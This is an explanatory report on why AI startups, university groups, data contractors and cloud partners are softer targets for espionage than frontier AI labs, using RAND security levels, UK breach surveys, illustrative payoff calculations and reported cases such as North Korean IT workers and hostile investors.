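# Startups, university labs and data contractors as softer targets than frontier AI labs

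## What makes an organisation a softer target?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Foreign governments and competitors want what these labs know, and the labs have hired former intelligence officers to guard it. But labs also rent computers, buy training material, send unreleased models out for testing, and take ideas and staff from universities and smaller companies. Organisations with far smaller security teams, or none, therefore hold some of what the labs know, and many of them have valuable secrets of their own.

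Five kinds of organisation come into it:

- AI startups, young companies that train or adapt their own models. They have the finished models as well as the knowledge of how they made them, though usually for models less capable than a frontier lab's.
- University groups, which mostly have unpublished methods, early results and people who will later work at labs. Research security is the name for the rules and practices that protect such work from theft and undisclosed foreign influence.
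- Data contractors, firms that recruit people to write, label or grade the material on which labs train models. A contractor has no need for the model itself, but its grading instructions can reveal what a lab wants its next model to do.
- Outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test a model's abilities or safety, often before release. Most of them query the model remotely, so they learn what it can do and where its safeguards fail without ever having a copy.
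- Cloud partners, companies that rent out computers to train models or run models for others. Of the five, these are the ones most likely to have a frontier lab's complete model on their machines.

### Weights and know-how

The secrets are model weights and training know-how. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training know-how is knowledge of how to build one: methods, data, grading rules, failed experiments and plans.

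Model weights are easier to guard than know-how, which is partly why *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on them. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to spot, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. Know-how is smaller and more scattered. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), locates it in code, documents, messages and people's heads. (The report's "algorithmic insights" are slightly narrower than know-how because they exclude raw datasets.) Experts at a workshop for the report thought that some of the field's most important ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The risk also grows with every employee or contractor who has to work with an idea to do their job, and a lab with many suppliers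 generally has many such people.

Whether stolen weights or a stolen method is more useful depends on the thief. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen method produces no model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers for training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained an advantage that compounded from one model to the next. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good stolen method can substitute for a lot of hardware. However, the thief can lose that advantage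 within weeks if others discover the method independently.

### The attacker's choice

A softer target is an organisation from which an attacker can take a particular secret with fewer resources, or less risk of exposure, than from a better defended holder. How soft it is depends on the secret and the attacker. A data contractor is not a target for someone who wants model weights. A cloud company may be very hard to hack but easier to join as an employee, which makes it softer for an intelligence service with recruits to place than for a criminal working remotely. The same organisation can also protect some secrets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it could be reasonable for a company to protect its weights against state hackers but its know-how only to ordinary corporate standards.

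Attackers also vary. Victims often cannot be sure who attacked them, so "state-linked" here means that a named source has tied the attacker to a government, and that link is only as certain as the source is.

A simple way to write down the attacker's choice is:

payoff = value × chance of success − cost − (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

Value means value to this attacker. The loss if exposed might be an arrested agent, new sanctions or a hacking tool that no longer works once defenders know about it. The numbers below are invented and use arbitrary units, only to show how the terms interact.

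| Target | Value | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 100 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Data contractor | 30 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Same contractor after hardening | 30 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 |

An attacker who targets the lab expects to gain 5 (100 × 0.05), spends 3 and expects to lose 2 through exposure (0.4 × 5), for a payoff of zero. An attacker who targets the contractor expects to gain 12, spends 1 and expects to lose 0.5, for a payoff of 10.5. The contractor's secret is worth less than a third as much, but the attacker is eight times as likely to get it. After hardening, the payoff from attacking the contractor falls to 0.5 (3 − 1 − 1.5), which makes the attack barely worthwhile.

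Most of that improvement comes from the lower chance of success. If the contractor had only improved its detection of intruders, with exposure up to 0.3 and success still at 0.4, the payoff would have been 9.5. Detection deters an attacker who has something to lose. With a loss of 50 instead of 5, better detection alone would have reduced the payoff from 6 to −4. The smaller loss is probably more realistic for a foreign service whose hackers will never stand trial.

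British officials reason the same way. Innovate UK's guidance in *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, a scheme that part-funds security checks for small technology firms, states that "State actors will make a risk-benefit decision on who to target". It adds that better protection makes theft harder and detection more likely, which are two of the terms in the formula. The guidance gives no data to support the officials' view of how adversaries behave.

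If attackers do behave this way, hardening one target may just send them to another that nobody has hardened, which is called displacement. Suppose a second contractor has the same material and has changed nothing. The payoff from attacking it is still 10.5, so the attacker goes there, and the lab that owns the secret gains very little from the first contractor's efforts. If every contractor hardens, the best remaining payoff among them is 0.5, and an attacker who values the lab's secret at more than 110, rather than the 100 in the example, will do better to attack the lab directly.

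Displacement assumes that an attacker has to choose between targets, but a well-staffed state may not have to. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and notes that once a state has built its tools, using them again costs little extra. Such an attacker can pursue every target with a positive payoff at the same time. Hardening one target then protects it without diverting the attacker to another.

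### More holders, more chances

The risk to a secret depends on how many organisations have access to it, as well as how weak each one is. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of losing a secret over some period, and each of its six suppliers has a 15% chance. The chance that at least one of the seven loses it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85⁶), or about 64%. Making the lab perfectly secure would reduce this only to 62%, while halving the risk at each supplier would reduce it to 40%.

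That arithmetic rests on two assumptions, and both often fail.

One assumption is independence, meaning that a breach at one organisation makes a breach at the next no more or less likely. But suppliers tend to use the same software, and a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier or piece of software they trust. If one shared flaw accounted for all of the risk, the chance of at least one breach would be 15% rather than 64%, but all six suppliers would be breached together. A password stolen from one company may also open an account at another, and an alarm at one may put the rest on guard.

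The other assumption is that each organisation has the whole secret. This is about right for weights on a cloud partner's machines, but usually wrong for know-how, since a data contractor sees its own tasks and little of the overall recipe. If each of the six suppliers had a different sixth of a secret that was useless in pieces, a thief working only through suppliers would need to breach all six, at odds of roughly 1 in 88,000, and the lab's own 5% would again be nearly the whole risk. Most know-how probably lies somewhere between these cases, because fragments are worth something. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and places have the complete picture, as the central principle for protecting it. The chance of losing the full secret could therefore be far lower than the 64% chance of a breach somewhere.

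### How well the frontier labs defend themselves

An organisation is a softer target if its security is weaker than that of the frontier labs, which have been strengthening theirs quickly, including by hiring for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence services that seek secrets or recruits. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) takes these counts from Reuters, which compiled them from the records of Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking firm. Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000, and demand for experienced people exceeds supply, so each person a lab hires leaves fewer for other organisations.

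The labs have also restricted physical access. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times investigation that found turnstiles and "tented spaces" closing off parts of OpenAI's offices. At Meta, the group working on advanced AI has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. In the formula, these measures mostly lower an attacker's chance of success.

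Other measures concern people, and these mostly raise the chance that an attacker will be exposed. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. It also describes its vetting as strict. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before they get access, and sometimes afterwards. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that people using false identities had applied to work there. Approaches to existing staff are harder to screen for because they rarely open with a request for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, describes approaches that start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. A reporting channel helps in these cases by giving staff a known person or office that takes reports of suspicious approaches and acts on them.

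Hiring and turnstiles measure effort. For an estimate of what the effort achieves, most people in the field use the five security levels that RAND set out for model weights. RAND drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, among them going after less secure copies and going through vendors, and asked experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A company reaches a level when it can probably withstand the matching kind of attacker:

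- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy opportunities.
- Level 3: organised crime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5: the operations those same states care about most, by people whose expertise, as the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts it, is years ahead of anything public.

The later RAND study has a parallel scale for protecting know-how. Its first two levels are mostly good corporate practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. Companies may need government help with some of these measures.

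The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that they are "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision but a less persuasive defence, because Anthropic had written in its own August risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer does better. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate analysis, also puts the frontier companies at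 about level 3. The exact rating is uncertain, but nobody in this exchange, including Anthropic, claims that the labs could reliably stop a determined state.

Rosen's list of what the labs would need to do to reach a higher level of security includes cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive material, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Both measures would slow the work of improving models.

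Frontier labs are therefore harder targets, but they are not safe. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that foreign spies are going after the leading companies more often and more aggressively. The invented example gave the attacker a 5% chance of success against the lab. If that chance rose above 15.5% and nothing else changed, the attacker's payoff from the lab would exceed the 10.5 from the unhardened contractor. The contractor would still be the softer target, but a state that could manage only one operation would attack the lab.

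## Why do small organisations lack security teams, vetting and reporting channels?

Small organisations do less of almost everything that security involves, and the clearest figures on this are British. For DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by phone, and weighted the answers to match the business population. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

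| Share of UK businesses with | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250+ staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| A formal policy on cyber risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| A board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| A formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| An outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

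The use of outside providers is the only exception to the pattern, probably because large businesses have their own specialists. In businesses with 10 to 49 staff, a general office manager most often had the main responsibility for cyber security.

An AI startup probably does better than these averages, which also cover farms and restaurants. Among information and communication companies of all sizes, 49% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 25% of all businesses. But the survey is about cyber security, so it provides little information about spies who approach staff in person.

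The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the British security service MI5, found that 39% of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure in place and that 55% do not screen new staff before they start. Both figures come from the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, a July 2025 press release that gives no sample size, survey date or sector for them. The release also presents another statistic carelessly. It quotes a minister as saying that 98% of businesses lack the knowledge to identify security threats, then reports that 98% of the firms in a pilot scheme now have that knowledge.

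NPSA's 39% is hard to reconcile with the national breaches survey, in which 81% of businesses had at least three of eight basic technical controls, leaving at most 19% with fewer. NPSA must have surveyed a different group of companies or counted measures differently. If it surveyed young technology firms, its figures may describe AI startups better than the national survey does, but as published they are only a rough indication.

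### Cost, hiring and who bears the loss

The most obvious cause is that much of security is a fixed cost. OpenAI's *Security engineer insider threat detection and response*, a job advertisement, lists base pay of $266,000 to $385,000, plus equity, for one engineer. If a 20-person firm and a 4,000-person company both pay an average of $200,000, one engineer at the bottom of that range would add 6.7% to the small firm's payroll and 0.03% to the large one's. A desk staffed day and night is even harder to afford. A week has 168 hours, so staffing it takes more than four full-time people, which is more than a fifth of the small firm's headcount.

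Frontier labs have also pushed up pay for experienced security staff. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience at $140,000 to $275,000, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. For a senior investigator, OpenAI now requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers $230,400 to $500,000 before equity. Ma reports that the chip company Nvidia also hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026. A 20-person firm would not have hired an investigator anyway, so this competition probably matters most to mid-sized organisations, such as a data contractor with several hundred staff, which could use one and might have afforded one at the 2024 salary.

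Screening is cheap and a firm pays for it one hire at a time, so neither of these causes explains why so many firms skip it. NPSA's *Employment screening* lists checks on identity, right to work, employment history, qualifications, criminal record, finances and time spent overseas. A small firm could do the simplest of them in an afternoon.

The more likely reason is how young companies recruit. Founders tend to hire former colleagues first, and formally checking them seems pointless and a little insulting. By the time they begin hiring strangers, the firm is used to working without checks and usually needs the new person immediately. There is no good data on how often this happens, but it would explain why companies skip a check that costs so little.

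Investors and customers also care about speed. A startup has to show them progress before its money runs out, and they can see a new product much more easily than good security. Even the British government's campaign to protect such firms accepts, in Cambridge Network's *Keeping your innovation secure*, that they can find security hard to prioritise. One small professional-services business told Ipsos's interviewers that its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

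But the same people sometimes ask for more security. Another small business was looking into a government-backed security certificate because its clients had asked about it. The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold some kind of security certification rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Some of the firms in Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* applied for a government-backed security review partly to meet the expectations of customers and investors, though firms that volunteer for a review are probably keener on security than most.

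Small organisations would have a reason to underinvest in security even if their founders had plenty of time and money, because much of the loss from a theft can fall on somebody else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data contractor has a lab's grading rules. If someone stole them, the contractor would lose $1 million in business and the lab would lose $20 million of advantage. A security programme costing $500,000 a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 4%, saving the lab an expected $1.2 million a year but the contractor only $60,000. The programme is worth buying for the two of them together, but the contractor would be $440,000 a year worse off if it paid alone.

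A contract that made the contractor liable for the lab's losses would have a limited effect, because the contractor can't lose more than the whole company is worth. If that is $3 million, the security programme would be worth $180,000 a year to the contractor, still well below its price. The lab has to pay for the security itself, or make it a condition of the work and accept a higher bill.

Past breaches also give firms little reason to spend more on security. When Ipsos asked businesses that had identified a breach what the worst one had cost them, the median answer was £0, and the top 5% of answers started at £4,000. Most of these incidents were fraudulent emails. If someone copied a firm's method, the loss might not appear in these figures, because the firm would still have the original.

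### One approach at two companies

The example below is invented, but it follows a known method. An FBI spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Secretive Chinese network tries to recruit recently fired US government workers* warned that Chinese intelligence officers can pose as think tanks, academic institutions and recruiting firms. FedAgent's *Worries Grow that Laid Off Feds are Prime Targets to Become Spies* reports that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, described a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms that targeted AI researchers as well as former officials. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026), one firm offered a former senior State Department official money for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela. The think tank judged that the firm belonged to a network likely tied to China.

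In the example, the approach has four steps:

1. A recruiter on a professional network offers an engineer $400 for an hour's call about trends in AI training. Legitimate research firms make offers like this all the time.
2. The call covers only public information, and the money arrives promptly.
3. The recruiter pays more for a short written report, which is still fairly general.
4. The questions turn to current work. Which grading rules did the team change this month? Which experiments failed? The recruiter suggests keeping the arrangement private and asks for an introduction to a colleague.

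Ma reports that the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill counts secrecy, persistent questions and requests to meet colleagues among the warning signs. Here, all three appear only at the last step, when the engineer has already taken money twice and would be embarrassed to tell anyone.

At a frontier lab, the engineer has been briefed on this kind of offer and forwards the first message to the security desk. An investigator can't find the consultancy in a company register, then finds an earlier report from someone on another team who heard from a different consultancy last month. The two firms' websites share a server, as the sites in Lesser's network did. The desk warns all staff, asks who else has replied and calls a contact in government.

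OpenAI's job advertisements describe much of this work. Huxiu reports that the senior investigator must piece together scattered signals and deal with the police where necessary. Khosla Ventures' *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator* describes another OpenAI post, which involves watching public sources for signs that foreign governments are stealing intellectual property. Contact with government is also realistic, since OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin.

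At a 20-person firm, nobody has briefed the engineer, who mentions the offer to the founder over lunch. The founder has done a few paid calls like this and says it is fine as long as the engineer doesn't name any customers. Two weeks later a second engineer hears from the other consultancy and asks the office manager, who also looks after the computers, whether the message is spam. The office manager says it probably is. Nobody writes anything down, and the first engineer carries on to step four.

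Both engineers spoke up, and both answers were reasonable given what each person knew. The firm fails when the second report arrives, because nobody connects it with the first. A single odd message is weak evidence. NPSA's *Ongoing personnel security* (2014) makes a similar point about employees who turn against their employer: no single sign is likely to identify one reliably, only combinations of signs give cause for concern, and even those may well have an innocent explanation.

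A rough calculation shows how much it helps to connect the reports. Suppose 2% of such offers come from spies. If an offer is hostile, there is a 50% chance that a colleague will also hear from a firm on the same server, compared with 1% if it is genuine. With only the first report, the chance that the offer is hostile is 2%. With both reports, it rises to about 50%, which is easily enough to justify a phone call.

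A small firm may also receive too few suspicious approaches to notice a pattern. If a recruiter contacts one engineer at each of ten startups, each firm gets only one unremarkable message, whereas ten messages to engineers at one lab would all reach the same security team. Only someone outside the startups, such as a government contact point, could see the pattern, but official help is also limited. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

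Security measures at frontier labs do not always work either. Ma reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in autumn 2026 for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleges the engineer was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. Security staff learn about recruiters only if employees report them, which an employee already working for someone else will not do.

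### Not preventing, not noticing, and having nobody to tell

"Poor security" can mean that a firm fails to prevent an approach or a leak, fails to notice one, or has nobody for people to report one to. A study by Wiz, a cloud security company, found all three problems at well-known AI companies.

Wiz's *Exposure Report* was about what programmers call secrets, which are passwords, keys and tokens that let software into an account. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave them in code they publish on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The report, which SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) credits to Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, covered the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except a few that do not use GitHub. The researchers searched each company's main pages, old versions of code, deleted copies, logs and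 employees' personal accounts. They also looked for types of key, common in AI work, that standard scanners often miss.

The researchers verified at least one leaked secret at 65% of the companies they examined. At one company, a token in a deleted copy of code gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other leaked keys exposed the training data for many of the company's models.

A company whose leaked key still works when a stranger finds it has failed to prevent the leak and has probably failed to notice it. When Wiz tried to warn companies about such leaks, almost half of its messages did not arrive or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for these warnings.

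Every company on the list is prominent, and one is Anthropic, so the 65% does not show that small companies are more likely to leak keys than large ones. Wiz also sells tools for finding this kind of problem, and it did not show that anyone had misused the keys. But the companies with leaks were together worth more than $400 billion, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the leaks.

A firm can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. Screening may keep out an applicant with a false identity, but it does not stop someone from pressuring an honest employee later. Anthropic mentions this risk in its filing to go public, according to Constantin. Monitoring software on a work laptop will not pick up a call on an engineer's own phone. A reporting channel costs much less, since it mostly takes a named person who keeps notes, yet only half of British businesses with 10 to 49 staff have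 written guidance on whom to notify about a cyber breach.

Failure to notice breaches also makes the statistics hard to interpret, because a business can only report what it has noticed. In the breaches survey, 46% of small businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large ones. If small businesses were a third less likely to notice an incident, the true rates would be about the same. The survey's figures on losses are more relevant here but have the same problem. Among businesses that had identified a breach, 3% of large ones said they had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, compared with less than 0.5% of businesses overall. Large businesses may have more worth stealing, or they may be better at detecting theft.

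### What small firms have in their favour

A small firm has fewer people for a spy to recruit. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of accepting an offer, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 10% at a firm with 20 employees and almost 100% at a lab with 2,000. This advantage is partly offset because almost everyone at a small firm can see almost everything, while a recruit at a well-run lab can see only one part of the work.

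Colleagues at a small firm also know each other, so they are likely to notice when someone has unexplained money or starts asking about work outside their role. A newcomer with an invented past has to keep up the story in front of the whole company. These informal checks are weaker when staff work remotely, and friendship can make people slow to suspect each other or to voice their suspicions.

Small firms can rent good security, which is the strongest point in their favour. A startup that keeps its models with a large cloud provider gets guarded buildings and specialist server maintenance that it could not afford by itself. Smaller organisations told Ipsos's interviewers that they valued outside IT firms partly because those firms keep watch at night. A startup that uses such services carefully may be better protected against a purely technical attack than a much larger company that runs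 its own ageing machines.

The provider will still let in anyone who has a valid key, so the leaked token in Wiz's study would have given access to those 1,000 models however well the host defended its servers. The provider also won't hear about a recruiter's message unless someone at the firm reports it. Small companies can handle keys carefully, too. Among the companies where Wiz found no leak, the one with the largest GitHub presence had 60 public repositories and only 28 listed members.

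## What do AI startups hold, and how do spies reach it?

An AI startup's most obvious secrets are the ones it created. It may have found a cheaper way to train models, or built a specialised model that does one job, such as steering a robot arm, better than the frontier labs' general ones. Other startups design chips or robots, and a competitor with the drawings could skip years of failed prototypes. DiMolfetta notes that stealing this kind of research closes a technological gap without the expense or delay of doing the work. A small specialised model may suit a thief better than a frontier model because it runs on far fewer computers.

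Startups also hold other people's data and logins. A company that makes an AI assistant for hospitals may have patient records, and one whose software reads a bank's email needs a working login to the bank's systems. A spy who wants to get into the bank may find it easier to go through the startup.

Startups also hold what their founders remember. People who leave a frontier lab to start a company can't lawfully take documents with them, but they still know which methods worked and which experiments failed. Their company may therefore start with a good part of the lab's knowledge from a month earlier, before it has a product or any security staff. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so it is most valuable early on, when the company is least able to protect it.

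### The counterintelligence threshold

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argues in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that the US government notices important startups too late. He wrote it as testimony to Congress. The House Intelligence Committee lists him as one of three witnesses at a hearing on whether US security institutions can keep up with current threats. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, had listed the hearing for 2 September 2026.

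Feith argues that during the Cold War, much of the most sensitive technology was inside government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small defence industry, so officials knew where to look. A lot of it now starts in young private companies. A company that few officials had reason to know about six months ago can suddenly matter because its prototype works or the military comes to depend on its product. It has then crossed what Feith calls a "counterintelligence threshold", meaning it has something Chinese intelligence has every reason to want.

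The US government has no systematic way to identify AI startups that spies might target. Officials usually learn about a company when it wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right person in government, or has already suffered a break-in or discovered a disloyal employee. According to Feith, China is looking for such companies and approaches them through hackers, investors, research partners, suppliers, customers and recruiters.

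The claim about Washington is mostly right. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024), a government bulletin also called "Safeguarding Our Innovation", lists existing checks and contacts. Federal agencies must vet small businesses that apply for certain research grants. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews some foreign deals and takes tips by phone and email, and the FBI's local offices take reports from companies that think they have been targeted. But officials act only after an application, a foreign deal or a tip. A startup that raises its money from American investors, never applies for a grant and has noticed nothing wrong could easily escape their attention.

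It is less clear that anyone could do much better. Feith describes kinds of company, such as a fusion firm with a breakthrough, but no actual startup that crossed the threshold unnoticed and then lost its technology. To spot one in advance, officials would have to predict which young companies will succeed, and even venture capitalists get many of those predictions wrong.

A rough filter might be good enough, though, if the help takes little staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 10,000 AI startups will cross the threshold this year. Officials look at funding, founders' previous jobs and spending on computers, and their filter flags 80% of those 50 companies and 5% of the rest. That gives them 40 companies that will cross the threshold and about 500 that won't, so only one flagged company in 13 needs help. If each gets a one-day briefing and a phone number, two or three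 officials could cover them all in a year. They couldn't give that many companies intensive protection, and the ten companies that the filter missed would get no help.

Some of the AI startups most worth protecting are easy to recognise, even though nobody can reliably predict a breakthrough. One sign is a founder who was running a training team at a frontier lab last month, which anyone can find out. Another is a contract that gives the startup logins to a bank's systems. Startups like these are worth attacking from the start, or very soon after.

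Governments can also protect a whole field rather than choose which companies to protect. DiMolfetta reports that recent executive orders directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect quantum computing research. The White House has told security agencies to help safeguard American AI, but has not created an equivalent framework for AI.

### Investors who ask questions and leave

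A startup that needs money has to persuade strangers to invest. Before they do, they carry out due diligence, which can cover the company's technology, customers, costs and plans. The founder may deliberately tell them ideas that are simple enough for someone to pass on in a phone call.

The US government issued "Safeguarding Our Innovation" on 24 July 2024 to warn startups about risks from investors, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups About Investment* (2024). In the bulletin, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reports that some US and European firms have accused investors from China of offering them money, obtaining proprietary data through due diligence and then withdrawing. It also describes a British firm that agreed to a takeover by an investor in China and began handing over technology early for part of the price. The investor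 later abandoned the deal, when the firm had already shared its intellectual property and was facing bankruptcy. The firm appears to be Smiths, which went into administration in early 2020. Computer Weekly reports that it had also lost work with Western militaries because of its links to China.

Investors can also get a startup's technology from its employees. The chief executive of a US startup that is suing over stolen trade secrets told Congress in 2023 that some Chinese venture capital firms may pay a startup's staff for its technology, then fund a competitor in China to sell it.

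In all these cases, the alleged motive was to obtain technology and later profit from it. None involves a named AI startup, and the Center gives no count of how often such cases occur. They would be hard to count, because honest investors also ask detailed questions and then decline to invest. If a founder pitches to 40 investors and two invest, the other 38 have still learned something about the company, and a spy among them would look like any other investor who declined.

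This makes the method attractive to an attacker. In the payoff formula, the chance of exposure is low, and so is the loss if exposed, because asking questions is usually legal. An attacker can lower the risk further by routing the money through an American fund or by becoming a limited partner, a fund investor who doesn't run the fund. The Center acknowledges that some of these arrangements are routine and legal.

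This approach exploits a small company's need for cash. A startup with four months of money left will find it hard to refuse an investor's questions, and probably has nobody assigned to check who is behind a fund. The Center warns specifically about investors who prey on struggling firms. A frontier lab also has to raise money, but it usually has several bidders and enough bargaining power to avoid discussing its training methods.

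### Applicants under false identities

Someone hired under a false identity can get the same material from inside the company while drawing a salary. The best-documented cases involve North Korea, which has sent thousands of IT workers to neighbouring countries to get remote jobs in richer ones, with help from accomplices in the employers' countries.

Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, tracked more than 130 of these identities for Okta, which sells identity software. They linked the identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies, over a period ending in mid-2025 that CyberScoop puts at four years. That is about 50 interviews per identity but only 1.3 per company, which suggests that the workers applied widely and had little interest in any particular firm's secrets. At most 10% of the candidates got a follow-up interview.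 Okta withheld some details of its method to avoid alerting the workers, so the figures are hard to check.

Interviews at AI companies, and at other businesses adding AI to their products, rose markedly from mid-2023, though Conant and Tilley do not say what share of all interviews these made up. They think the workers were probably just applying for a growing number of AI jobs. Half of all the targets were not technology companies.

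The main motive is money. Fortune reports a defector's account that each worker has to earn $10,000 a month, and a UN estimate that the scheme has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. But workers who take a job for the wages still have an engineer's access, and some have stolen data and tried to extort their employers, often after the employer moved to dismiss them. Conant and Tilley also see early signs that the jobs are becoming a route for deliberate data theft.

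The clearest AI case is a defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment. According to the Department of Justice, workers in one scheme gained access to sensitive data and source code, including technical data from this contractor that the US restricts under its arms export rules. The unauthorised access lasted from about 19 January to 2 April 2024. The department reports that a court later sentenced two Americans for their part in the scheme. It is unclear whether the workers wanted the data from the start or came across it in a job they took for the pay. The case also fits poorly with Feith's argument, because Washington already treated the contractor's technology as sensitive under its export rules, and the workers still got in.

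North Korea does not seem to single out small companies. Its IT workers and their accomplices fraudulently got jobs at more than 100 US firms, many of them among the country's 500 largest, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. They don't overlook new companies either. Researchers studied these workers by setting up a fake startup, according to Schneier's *Studying Fraudulent North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

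The problem has probably grown since Okta's study. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, about twice its total a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Better detection could account for some of the increase. CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, says applicants are using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Endorsed, a hiring-security startup, finds North Korean fraud patterns in half of remote IT applications (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). This figure is less reliable than Amazon's, because Endorsed benefits from concern about fake applicants and a pattern does not prove who applied. Conant and Tilley note that people who secretly hold several remote jobs can look similar.

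A small firm sees too few of these applications to spot a pattern, as with recruiters' messages, while Amazon's staff have thousands to learn from. Looking a candidate up online may not help, since Okta found in a 2026 follow-up that North Korean workers had abused genuine LinkedIn profiles.

AI startups also hire quickly and often remotely, and Conant and Tilley think the rush to build engineering teams can weaken screening. Software developers often get broad access on their first day, which in a small startup may cover nearly everything the company has.

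### Partners, customers and travel

A business partner can get technology with the owner's consent and then use it in ways the owner never agreed to. NPSA gives the example of Bombardier, Kawasaki, Siemens and Alstom, which each formed a joint venture with one of two Chinese state-owned companies. Within three years, Chinese firms had allegedly started making high-speed trains based on the foreign technology. They allegedly also broke licences that limited the technology's use to China, and they now compete abroad with the companies that supplied it.

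The motive here was commercial use of the technology. All four foreign companies were large, so the example does not show that partners are more dangerous to startups. But a startup would find it harder to pay for a lawsuit abroad or to leave a partner that provided most of its revenue.

Even an honest partner may be forced to help spies. *Secure Innovation*, a guide for young technology companies from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, warns that Chinese law lets intelligence agencies compel people and organisations to help them, with no right to refuse. It also says a non-disclosure agreement is unlikely to stop a partner that is hostile from the start.

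A foreign intelligence service may be able to get a startup's model weights by posing as a customer. Many businesses want to run AI on their own machines to keep their data private, and a startup that agrees may have to give them a copy of the model. If only the contract prevents copying, a front company could buy a licence and pass the weights to the service.

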